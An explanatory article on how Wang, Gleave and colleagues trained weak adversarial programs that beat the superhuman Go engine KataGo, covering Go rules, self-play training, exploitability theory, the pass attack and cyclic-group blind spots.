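# Cyclic-group exploits against superhuman Go engines, and what they show about training on wins

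## How does a Go engine learn from winning and losing?

A Go engine is a computer program that plays the board game Go. The strongest engines became far better than any human by playing millions of games against themselves and learning from who won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019 and which was the strongest publicly available engine at the time. Their program plays Go badly, but it beats KataGo by capturing a large ring-shaped group of its stones.

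The line of programs behind KataGo began with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, 2023). AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, a method called self-play (according to the textbook *Learning to Play*, 2026).

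### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Engines need unambiguous rules, and *The game of Go* (Tromp, 2014) gives a set in ten lines, the Tromp-Taylor rules. Stones of one colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group along those lines are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. If a move leaves stones of both colours without liberties, the opponent's come off first. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board, so two players cannot capture and recapture the same stone forever.

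An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of them, that a group encloses. Suppose a Black group has a single one-point eye and White has filled every liberty outside. White can now play in the eye, because that move takes the group's last liberty and captures it. A group with two separate eyes is safe. A White stone in either eye would have no liberty and would not take Black's last one, so it would be removed immediately and leave the board unchanged, which superko forbids. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if its owner cannot save it against correct play. *KataGo's Supported Go Rules* (2021), the KataGo project's rules page, defines a stricter notion that a program can check, in which a group is pass-alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with any number of consecutive moves.

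A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that borders only on their colour. White, who moves second, usually gets a fixed bonus called komi, which Wang and colleagues set at 6.5 points. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A program counts the board as it stands, although KataGo's version of Tromp-Taylor first removes enemy stones within pass-alive groups. Any other stone stays on the board, even if any human would call it dead, and the empty area around it then borders on both colours and counts for neither player.

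### Capturing races and cyclic groups

A capturing race occurs when two neighbouring, opposing groups both lack two eyes and neither can escape, so each can live only by capturing the other first. In the simplest case, each group has three liberties, none of them shared, and Black moves first. Each move fills one of the opponent's liberties. After two moves each, both groups have one liberty left, and Black captures on the next move.

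If White has a fourth liberty and Black again moves first, White still has one liberty after Black's third move, and White's third move takes Black's last. In simple races like this, the side to move wins if it has at least as many liberties as its opponent, so playing one move elsewhere in an even race loses the group. Shared liberties, eyes and repeated captures make liberties harder to count, and miscounting by one can lose the whole group.

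A cyclic group is a connected group that forms a ring around other stones. In this example, X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point. We assume White's outer stones are alive and leave Black no way out.

```
. O O . O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O O X .
O X . . . X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The sixteen Black stones form one group, connected in a closed ring. The ring has five liberties, two outside and three inside. The six White stones inside have only the three inner liberties, which they share with the ring. Neither group has two eyes, so the two are in a capturing race, and counting the ring's liberties requires looking both inside and outside it. Gleave and colleagues note that large rings rarely occur in human games. KataGo misjudged them badly.

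### Training by self-play

KataGo follows the recipe of AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general version of AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues start from a neural network with random parameters and no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. For a position $s$ the network computes

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

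where $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities over the possible moves, and $v$ is a number that estimates the final result. The output that proposes moves is the policy head, and the output that estimates the result is the value head.

The network can pick a move in a single pass, but the engine improves on that pick with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each round of the search, called a playout, follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The engine adds that position, gets the network's estimate of it, and uses the estimate to update the averages of the positions along the path. The number of positions the engine examines for one move is its number of visits.

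At every step of the way down, a formula picks the move to follow. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives it as

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

and the playout takes the candidate $c$ with the highest total. $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions searched so far below $c$, from the point of view of the player to move. $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy head gives the move. $N(c)$ counts the playouts that have already gone through $c$, and the sum over $c'$ adds up the playouts of all candidates at that position. The constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$, 1.1 in KataGo, sets the weight of exploration.

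The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability that few playouts have tried. Suppose 100 playouts have gone through the candidates at some position. A move with policy probability 0.3 and one playout gets a bonus of 1.1 × 0.3 × 10 / 2 = 1.65, which is large on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A move with probability 0.01 and one playout gets 0.055. Unless that second move already has a better average than its rivals, the search won't try it again for a long time. So the search corrects the network, but it spends most of its playouts on moves the network already favours. Where a line stops before the end of the game, the search uses the value head's estimate of the result.

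When the search ends, the share of playouts that went to each move forms a new list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, usually better than the raw $\mathbf{p}$. The engine draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and plays both sides in this way until the game is over. The program then scores the final board by the rules and records $z$, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This is the win signal. Positions from the game become training examples, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

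$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows with the error in the forecast result, and the second grows as the policy head departs from the search. The third, weighted by the constant $c$ (unrelated to the candidate moves above), keeps the parameters small. The updated network then plays the next games. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better targets. The opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner, and Gleave and colleagues call this a natural curriculum, a sequence of gradually harder challenges.

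The network trains only on positions that arise in these games, weighted by how often they arise. This is called the self-play distribution. Wu widened it in several ways. KataGo mixes random noise into the policy probabilities at the start of each search, so that playouts also reach moves with a low rating. It plays 5% of its games with extra free moves for Black, starts another 5% from unusual openings, and in 2.5% of positions branches off to try an alternative move. These changes were partly meant to prepare the engine for positions that arise when both sides play badly and that strong players never reach. Another setting narrows the distribution. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo keeps fewer of the positions for training, down to one in ten.

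### What KataGo adds

A game of Go lasts for hundreds of moves but yields only one bit of information about who won. Wu treats this scarcity as the main limit on training the value head, and several of KataGo's changes to the training method address it. One is to play most moves quickly. In the main run of Wu's paper, KataGo did a full search on a quarter of the turns (600 playouts at first, later 1,000) and a short one on the rest, and it trained only on positions with a full search. The short searches let it finish more games, and so collect more results, in the same time.

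KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will hold each point of the board at the end, since these determine who wins. Training compares the ownership predictions with the finished board. Wu explains that this helps the network locate its mistakes. If the engine loses because it misjudged one corner, the loss alone doesn't show which part of the board was at fault, but the ownership error is large in that corner and small elsewhere. In test runs of about two days, training without the ownership and score targets took roughly 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's reply, and training without that target took about 1.3 times as long. The ownership and reply predictions only speed up training and are not used to choose moves.

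Besides the board position, KataGo's network receives inputs that mark the stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, the stones that a series of forced capture threats would take, and the areas that are pass-alive. The network consists mostly of convolutions, layers that combine each point with its near neighbours, so information from a distant part of the board reaches a point only after many layers. Wu added layers that compute averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back to every point.

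In one respect KataGo does not play purely to win. The search maximises the sum of a win term, +1 or −1, and a smaller term for the margin:

$$u_{\mathrm{score}}(x) = c_{\mathrm{score}} \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the final score difference, $x_0$ the network's prediction of it at the start of the search, $b$ the width of the board, and $c_{\mathrm{score}}$ a weight that Wu set at 0.5 and lowered to 0.4 after two days. On a full-size board, a result 19 points better than predicted adds 0.2, compared with a gap of 2 between winning and losing. Wu included the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. The term is a small departure from learning from wins alone, though the rules determine the score just as they determine the winner.

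KataGo's training uses no human games, and no person rates a move or a position at any point. The result, the margin and the ownership map all come from applying the rules to a finished board. The policy targets come from the search, so they rest partly on the network's own estimates. The value targets also rest partly on those estimates for the 2.5% of positions where KataGo branches off, because it uses the search's estimated winning chance there instead of a result.

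### How strong was the 2022 network?

The main run in Wu's paper took 19 days on up to 28 graphics processors (GPUs) and produced 4.2 million games. He roughly estimated that the network reached strong professional level within two days. Volunteers later continued the training on their own machines. In 2022, Wang and colleagues attacked a network that their paper calls Latest. Its training had used 56.6 million self-play games and at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days of computing, where one V100 GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day.

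Nobody had measured this network's strength in matches against top professionals, so Wang and colleagues estimated it in two ways. One was to look at KGS, an online Go server, where bots running a slightly older network without search ranked among humans from the European top 100. They treat this ranking with caution because people play less seriously online, some may cheat with engines, and a human can play the same bot repeatedly and learn its habits.

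Wang and colleagues' other estimate chains together comparisons on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. Facebook's engine, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals while using 80,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues assume that it would beat the best living player, rated 3845, at least nine times in ten, which puts it at 4245 or above. The final version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, and the best KataGo network in Wu's paper was about level with that version, so they rate this older KataGo at 4395 with 80,000 visits. They estimate that reducing the visits to 1,600 lowers its rating by about 834 points. The 2022 network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the older KataGo at 1,600 visits, which places it another 823 points lower, at about 2738. They estimate the 2022 network's ratings with more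 search from test games.

| Search per move | Estimated Elo | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2738 | Weak professional |
| 8 playouts | about 3063 | Top 500 in the world |
| 512 playouts | about 4500 | More than 600 points above the best human |
| 4,096 visits | No figure given | Much stronger than the best humans |

Some steps in this estimate are uncertain. Twenty wins out of twenty show, at 95% confidence, only that the win rate is at least about 83%, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and the step from 1,600 to 80,000 visits is an extrapolation. But the estimate would have to be more than 600 Elo points too high for the network at 512 playouts to be only as strong as the best human, and at 4,096 visits it searches eight times as much. Adding up Elo differences also relies on an assumption that is harder to check, which is that strength is transitive, so that a player who beats the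 engine would also beat the people the engine beats. The program that Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so no single rating can describe it.

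## Why was self-play expected to leave no easy exploit?

Before 2022, there were good reasons to think that no weak program could beat a superhuman Go engine. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's win is the other's loss, and an engine in self-play trains entirely against an opponent that is trying to beat it. Any easy trick should turn up during training, win some games against the engine, and stop working once the network learns to counter it. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as a target partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that an attacker in Go can choose only among the legal moves, and that an engine can improve its worst games without giving up average strength, whereas in some other fields the two goals conflict.

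### Perfect play and exploitability

In theory, Go has a perfect strategy. The superko rule keeps games finite, so one could work backwards from every possible ending and mark each position, together with the moves that led to it, as won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost otherwise. A komi of 6.5 points rules out draws, so one colour can force a win from the empty board. A player who follows the marks plays a minimax strategy, which secures the best result anyone can guarantee against the strongest possible opponent. Nobody can carry out this calculation, because Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions.

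Exploitability measures how far a player falls short of this. Let $u(\sigma,\pi)$ be the average result of strategy $\sigma$ against strategy $\pi$, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Then

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi) - v^{*}$$

where $v^{*}$ is the value of the game, the average result when both sides play perfectly. If the players swap colours between games, each holds the winning colour half the time and $v^{*}$ is 0. A minimax strategy then has exploitability 0, and a player whom some opponent beats every time has exploitability 1. Finding the maximum over all strategies is out of reach in Go, but any actual opponent gives a lower bound. An opponent that wins 90% of its games shows that the exploitability is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

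Self-play resembles a search for the opponent that would beat the learner most often, because at each step training searches for a way to beat the current learner. If no strategy could beat the learner more than half the time, its exploitability would be zero by definition. But training may stop finding improvements either because none exist or because it searched too few strategies, so the lack of further improvement doesn't guarantee that the learner has no exploit.

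### What the convergence proofs assume

Mathematicians have proved that some idealised forms of self-play reach an unexploitable strategy. Wang and colleagues cite fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, and its extension by Heinrich and colleagues (2015) to games with many moves. In each round of fictitious play, the learner works out the best reply to the mixture of everything played so far and adds that reply to the record. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average over the record approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In such games, each strategy in the pair is a minimax strategy.

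Rock-paper-scissors shows why the record matters. The only unexploitable strategy is to choose each move with probability one third. Suppose plain self-play trains each new player to beat the latest one, and the first player always plays Rock. The second will always play Paper, the third Scissors, and the fourth Rock again. Each new player beats its predecessor but loses every game to its successor, so the exploitability is still 1 after a million rounds.

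Fictitious play also begins with Rock and answers with Paper, so the record holds one of each. Against that mixture, Paper earns 1/2 on average, Scissors 0 and Rock −1/2, so the learner plays Paper again. With one Rock and two Papers on record, Paper and Scissors both earn 1/3. We break ties by choosing the move the learner did not just play, which here is Scissors. The table shows both procedures.

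| Round | Plain self-play: move | Plain self-play: exploitability | Fictitious play: move | Record (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |
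| 12 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 4, 5, 3 | 1/12 |
| 102 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 34, 35, 33 | 1/102 |

The individual moves in fictitious play keep cycling in runs of three, and only their average settles. A player who faced only the latest reply, and knew what it was, could still win every game.

The proof requires averaging over all past opponents, an exact best reply in every round, and a correct answer in every position an opponent could bring about. AlphaZero-style training mostly doesn't meet these conditions. People play against KataGo's latest network, not an average of all its networks. Training does reuse some older games, but only from a sliding window of recent data. By the default formula that Tseng and colleagues give, a run that has produced a billion training positions draws on about the latest 34 million. In those games, old networks play themselves, so the new network doesn't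 learn from them how to beat the old ones.

The best replies are also only approximate, because the search behind each update may barely explore a refutation whose first move the network rates very low.

The largest gap is in position coverage. At 300 moves a game, the 56.6 million games behind the 2022 network contain about 17 billion positions, a tiny fraction of $10^{172}$. In positions outside those games, the engine relies on its network to generalise from similar ones and on search to correct its errors, and the convergence proofs cover neither. This gap probably matters more in Go than the missing average, because a perfect Go player never needs to mix strategies. Past opponents are therefore useful mainly for keeping old attacks in the training data.

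### Do strong players stop going in circles?

A game is non-transitive where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that plain self-play takes transitivity for granted. It assumes that a network which beats its predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, the results between any set of players split into two parts:

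$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v,w)$$

Here $\phi(v,w)$ is positive if $v$ tends to beat $w$, $f$ gives each player a single rating, and $c$ is a cyclic part in which every player's gains against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. In rock-paper-scissors, all ratings are equal and $c$ accounts for all of $\phi$. If $c$ is zero, any improvement against one opponent is an improvement against all. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that a limited set of players can hide a cycle, just as someone who had only seen Rock play Paper would conclude that Paper is the better move.

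The case for self-play in Go depends on how large the cyclic part is among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the set of all possible Go strategies contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, the two players first place stones on separate halves of the board, each in an order that encodes an identification number. Each player then reads the other's number and looks up in a fixed table who is supposed to win, and the designated loser resigns. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, so it can hold a cycle of any length up to the number of identification numbers.

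Such strategies play terrible Go. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with strength as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. Players of middling strength have many styles that beat one another in circles. As play approaches perfection, fewer styles remain and the stronger player wins.

To test the idea, they sampled about 1,000 programs for each of several games, using standard search methods with varying depths and random seeds, and recorded how every program did against every other. They then found the equilibrium mixture of the whole set, took the programs in that mixture as the top group, removed them and repeated this on the rest. Large groups indicate a lot of cycling. In the real games, the groups were largest at middling strength. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same pattern in games that people played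 on the website Lichess in 2020, with the most cycling around the most common ratings and less towards the highest ratings.

Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning among their sampled programs. They kept a small population and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all of the real games. If the top is narrow, an already strong engine should need few opponents to keep improving, and self-play with a single opponent might be enough. Training against a population could make up for a wider top. Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a repair for Go engines but did not try it.

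This evidence is weaker for full-size Go than it looks, partly because the Go test used a 3-by-3 board. More importantly, nearly all the players in these samples, human or program, were trying to play well in general, apart from some programs that Czarnecki and colleagues built to lose on purpose. The samples can show that good players rank more neatly as they improve, but they can't rule out a bad player that has learned to beat one particular good one, because they included none. The theory doesn't rule it out either. In its strict form, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, but Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games don't fit this form exactly. They prove only that a higher group does at least as well as a lower one when each side plays its best mixture of strategies. They also mention that human players had found exploits against OpenAI Five,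 an engine for the video game Dota 2, and suggest that cycles may trouble learning algorithms more than people. Wang and colleagues later trained adversaries of the kind the samples lacked, bad players that beat a particular good one.

### Blind spots that people already knew

Go programmers had known for years that strong engines have odd weaknesses. In a ladder, one side repeatedly threatens to capture a group, and the other has only one way to extend it. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board, and whoever has a stone in the right place at the far end wins, often dozens of moves later. Beginners learn to read ladders early, yet engines can misjudge them even with thousands of playouts per move, as Wang and colleagues explain in an overview based on conversations with David Wu. Engines also sometimes failed to see that a very large group was about to lose its last liberty. Wu gave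 KataGo's network extra inputs that solve the ladder problem and reduce the other one.

Another gap was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an opening sequence so complicated that a player who misses one of several unusual moves falls behind. Wu added many of its variations to KataGo's training, while some other engines continued to play parts of it badly. In all these cases, a person noticed a weakness that self-play had not removed and fixed it by hand, which isn't possible when nobody has noticed the weakness.

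Wu had also noticed the cyclic weakness. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalls testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021. Other teams had trained these engines independently, and he recalls that all of them misjudged cyclic groups in the same way. In a post that luigi quotes in the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says that AlphaZero-style engines often misjudge cyclic groups, as they do ladders. He adds that such groups matter so rarely in natural games that the network has little pressure to learn a better method. These are his recollections, written after the exploit became public, and he gives no test scores. Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after their program had found it, and they report that nobody knew an opponent could exploit it consistently.

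### Early attacks on trained players

The idea of training an opponent to exploit one fixed player came from robotics simulations. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked programs that had learned by self-play to control simulated humanoid bodies in zero-sum contests. The attacker controlled another body in the same simulation and could affect its victim only through its own movements. The attacks worked, but Tseng and colleagues note that the victims performed below human level, so they may simply have been poor players. Wang and colleagues add that in those simulations small changes in the victim's movements are often enough to make it lose.

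Two papers from 2022 tested strong Go engines for exploits in different ways. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent to win whole games against a fixed victim, a private replica of AlphaZero. The aim was to approximate a best response to that victim. The opponent learns by AlphaZero-style training, but its search uses the victim's network to predict the victim's moves, and the victim gets more search as the opponent improves. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent won 90% of its games when the victim played without search and 65% when the victim used 800 visits. If each side played Black in half the games, the victim's exploitability was at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with it. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits this victim was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman.

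Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for positions that engines get wrong rather than for an opponent that could beat them. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two meaningless stones inside territory that already belonged to one player. They used KataGo with 800 playouts as the examiner, and counted a stone as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with a pass. The attack succeeded if the engine handled the original position correctly but, with the extra stones, misjudged its chance of winning by at least 0.5 or chose a move that lowered that chance by at least 0.5. They counted a game as a success if the attack worked on any position in it.

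Without search, two extra stones were enough to cause an error in 92% to 100% of games, depending on the engine and the type of error. KataGo, by far the strongest of the four engines, was the hardest to trick into a bad move, but Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo gave more reliable estimates of who was winning. Search helped once there was enough of it. Lan and colleagues tested KataGo on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and could still induce a losing move in every game when it used 25 playouts. With 50 playouts, they induced a losing move in 68% of the games and a wrong estimate of who was winning in 58% (the abstract gives 58% for losing moves).

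Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 cases and quickly agreed in 90 of them that the added stones were meaningless. They could also recognize the engine's moves as mistakes every time the networks played without search, but only 70% of the time when the engine used search.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a game into these positions. Wang and colleagues also object that in the altered record KataGo has just played a pointless move that it would not have chosen, and that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Part of the effect seems to come from the strange record. The network's input includes the most recent moves as well as the board, and Lan and colleagues found that it relied heavily on the last move. When they averaged its move probabilities with those for the same board after a reordered history, the success rate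 of one-stone attacks on its moves fell from 84% to 58%. Their positions show that the network generalises badly in places, but the wins by Timbers and colleagues are better evidence that an opponent can use such errors in a real game.

### Three working definitions of robustness

Exploitability alone is a poor standard for comparing engines. A perfect player might well beat every existing engine in nearly every game, giving them all an exploitability close to 1. The differences that matter in practice are how easily someone can find a winning strategy and how foolish the engine's losing moves are. Tseng and colleagues therefore use three definitions.

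An engine is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, making some decisions in its place, would never consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. An observer who knows everything about the game may choose any moment for the person to take over, but the person must play without hindsight. In Go, a human-robust engine must not lose games that a human could have saved by taking over for a while. It may still lose to a stronger engine, as long as an ordinary player could not have done better. Tseng and colleagues apply this test to opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing and the ability to query the engine's network.

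Training-compute robustness is the price of an attack. For an engine $\pi$ with a fixed amount of search per move, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\, C(\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}) : \pi_{\mathrm{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\}$$

where $C$ is the computing spent on training the adversary, which may use no more computing per move than the engine does. Since nobody can try every way of training an adversary, experiments can only show that the true price is no higher than some figure. An engine wins half its games against a copy of itself, so at $p = 0.5$ the price is never more than the engine's own training cost, and it is natural to state it as a share of that cost. If an engine took 20,000 V100 GPU-days to train and an adversary that took 1,000 wins half the games, its relative robustness is at most 5%.

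Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the engine's results against an adversary improve as it searches more per move. Tseng and colleagues, who call this definition more speculative, compare this with its improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the engine lacks this kind of robustness, even if the extra search makes it very strong against ordinary opponents.

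## How were the exploits found, and how often do they win?

Wang and colleagues say their attack was inspired by a board position that confused KataGo, which team member Michael Dennis had devised. Their paper includes a hand-made position of this kind, in which Black has several separate groups and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of the groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any two that are still separate. Once all the groups are connected, they surround a large White group, and Black captures it. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, it loses 40% of the games as Black, perhaps because one mistake anywhere in the long sequence loses the game.

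Nobody could expect to reach this position in a real game, and the same is true of the positions Lan and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues therefore trained an opponent that starts from an empty board and has to cause KataGo's mistakes with its own moves.

### Training against a fixed victim

During a game the adversary can only place stones or pass. It can also give the victim's network any position and see the move probabilities and estimated result, but not the network's weights. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has it, even if the engine's maker keeps the weights secret. The victim's network stays fixed throughout, as it does in an engine that people have already downloaded.

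Wang and colleagues explain in a conference talk that the training method, victim-play, is the AlphaZero loop with KataGo as the opponent. The training data includes only positions where the adversary is to move, because training on KataGo's turns would teach the adversary to play like KataGo.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network with random parameters. Copying KataGo's would have required access to its weights, and they also expected a random start to encourage exploration, whereas a copy might have just become a better Go player. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the victim's, and uses about one forty-eighth as much computation as the victim's to evaluate a position.

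A random network loses practically every game against a strong engine, so it would learn almost nothing from wins and losses alone. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the ownership map, help the adversary get started because it can learn from them even when it loses. It also starts against weak victims and progresses to stronger ones. KataGo's developers have published networks from the whole of its training, so the adversary can begin against an old, weak network and move to a stronger one when it wins often enough.

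The curriculum for the cyclic attack went through eleven networks without search, starting with an early one the same size as the adversary's own and ending with the 2022 network. It then kept the 2022 network and increased its search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, roughly doubling at each step. The adversary moved to the next step when it won more than half its games, or more than three quarters once the victim used search.

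### Searching with the victim's replies

In ordinary self-play, the search uses the player's own network to model the opponent, picking the replies that look best for the opponent. This makes sense when both players are the same program. An adversary that searched this way would plan for good replies that KataGo never plays and miss its actual mistakes.

Wang and colleagues replaced this with Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS. On its way down the tree, a playout at position $x$ continues to

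$$\text{next}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_c\, \mathrm{PUCT}(c) & \text{if the adversary is to move} \\ c \sim \pi^{v}(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if the victim is to move} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{v}$ is the list of move probabilities from the victim's policy head and $\sim$ means a random draw from it. The adversary still looks for its own best moves with the usual formula. The averages and counts in that formula leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. Such positions are also absent from the adversary's training data, so its value head has had no practice in judging them.

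Suppose a move wins for the adversary unless the victim plays one particular reply, and the victim's policy head gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search soon sends most of its playouts to the reply, because it is good for the opponent, and rates the move as a loss. A-MCTS follows the reply in only 2% of its playouts, so the move's average value is about 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96, close to a certain win. The move almost always works against this victim, although it would be a blunder against a good player.

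The basic version, A-MCTS-S (for "sample"), draws the victim's reply directly from the policy head. This matches how a victim plays without search, except that KataGo also averages its output over rotated and reflected copies of the board. A-MCTS-S++ includes this averaging and uses up to eight times the compute, but it did no better in tests.

When the victim does search, sampling from its policy head underestimates it, because the search may find a good reply that the policy head rates at only 2%. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, instead runs a separate search for the victim at every position in the tree where the victim is to move. With the victim's own settings, this models the victim perfectly, apart from randomness in the search. But it multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. An adversary that examines 600 positions per move against a victim with 4,096 visits would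 need about 2.5 million visits for each move.

The recursive search can help even when it simulates far fewer visits than the victim uses. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move, and in five of those losses it had reached a winning position. Wang and colleagues replayed the last winning position from each of the five with the recursive search. Simulating 100 victim visits found the right move in three of them and used about 60,000 extra visits, a small number compared with the victim's million. Simulating 100,000 found it in all five. The main results, however, come from the sampling version with 600 visits per move.

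### The pass attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary takes a small territory in one corner, lets KataGo have the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones but passes first. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

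We can see the effect on a 7 by 7 board, where X is the adversary (Black) and O is KataGo (White).

```
. . . . . . .
. X O O O O O
. . O X X X X
. . O X . . .
. . O X . . .
. . O X . . .
. . O X . . .
```

We assume that White could capture the lone Black stone on the left if play continued. Human players would therefore agree to remove it, and White would win 35.5 to 20, with 10 stones, 19 points of territory and a komi of 6.5. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules the stone stays on the board, and the 18 empty points around it count for neither player because they border both colours. Black has 9 stones and the 12 empty points in the corner, while White has 10 stones and the komi, so Black wins 21 to 16.5.

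This adversary played about 92,000 training games and took 20.4 V100 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the computing used for the 2022 network. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against that network playing without search. In a further sample of 250 games, the victim passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, the victim put its chance of winning above 99.5% every time. On average it expected to win by about 134 points, when one more pass would end the game and it would lose by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the 98.8% of these games that it won. So a neural network can learn to judge such positions, but KataGo had not learned to do so from its training games.

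The weakness was fairly easy to find. Wang and colleagues also wrote simple programs that used no learning and passed whenever passing would win. One played random moves as near the edge as possible and won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network playing without search. An older KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to a program that chose its moves entirely at random.

The pass attack works only when KataGo searches very little. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15.3% of its games with the sampling search and 87.8% with the recursive search. At 16 visits, even the recursive version won only 8%, and from 32 visits on the attack failed. An earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), reported winning over 80% of games against KataGo with nearly superhuman search, though another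 abstract of the same paper gives over 50%. The lower figures are more reliable because they come from the later paper, which repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches.

### Was the pass attack a real win?

Many Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, several pointed out that KataGo would have won the published games easily under any rules people use. Some thought KataGo was playing by human rules while the researchers scored the games by computer rules. One compared this to declaring that five stones in a row wins, then beating an engine that was still playing ordinary Go.

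Wang replied in the discussion that the adversary had trained under the same rules as KataGo. KataGo trains under many rule sets and receives the current one as an input to its network. The version of Tromp-Taylor used in these matches was at least as common in KataGo's training as any other rule set. Wu estimated that it made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting versions that differ only in details such as the treatment of repeated positions and self-capture. Wang and colleagues had turned off the settings that make KataGo pass earlier as a courtesy to human opponents.

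One critic then raised a more precise objection, that KataGo might have learned to leave dead stones alone because in training it does not have to capture enemy stones inside territory that pass-alive groups surround. That exception didn't apply to the published games, because White's groups were not pass-alive. After checking the definition, the critic withdrew the claim and called it surprising that self-play had left such a weakness.

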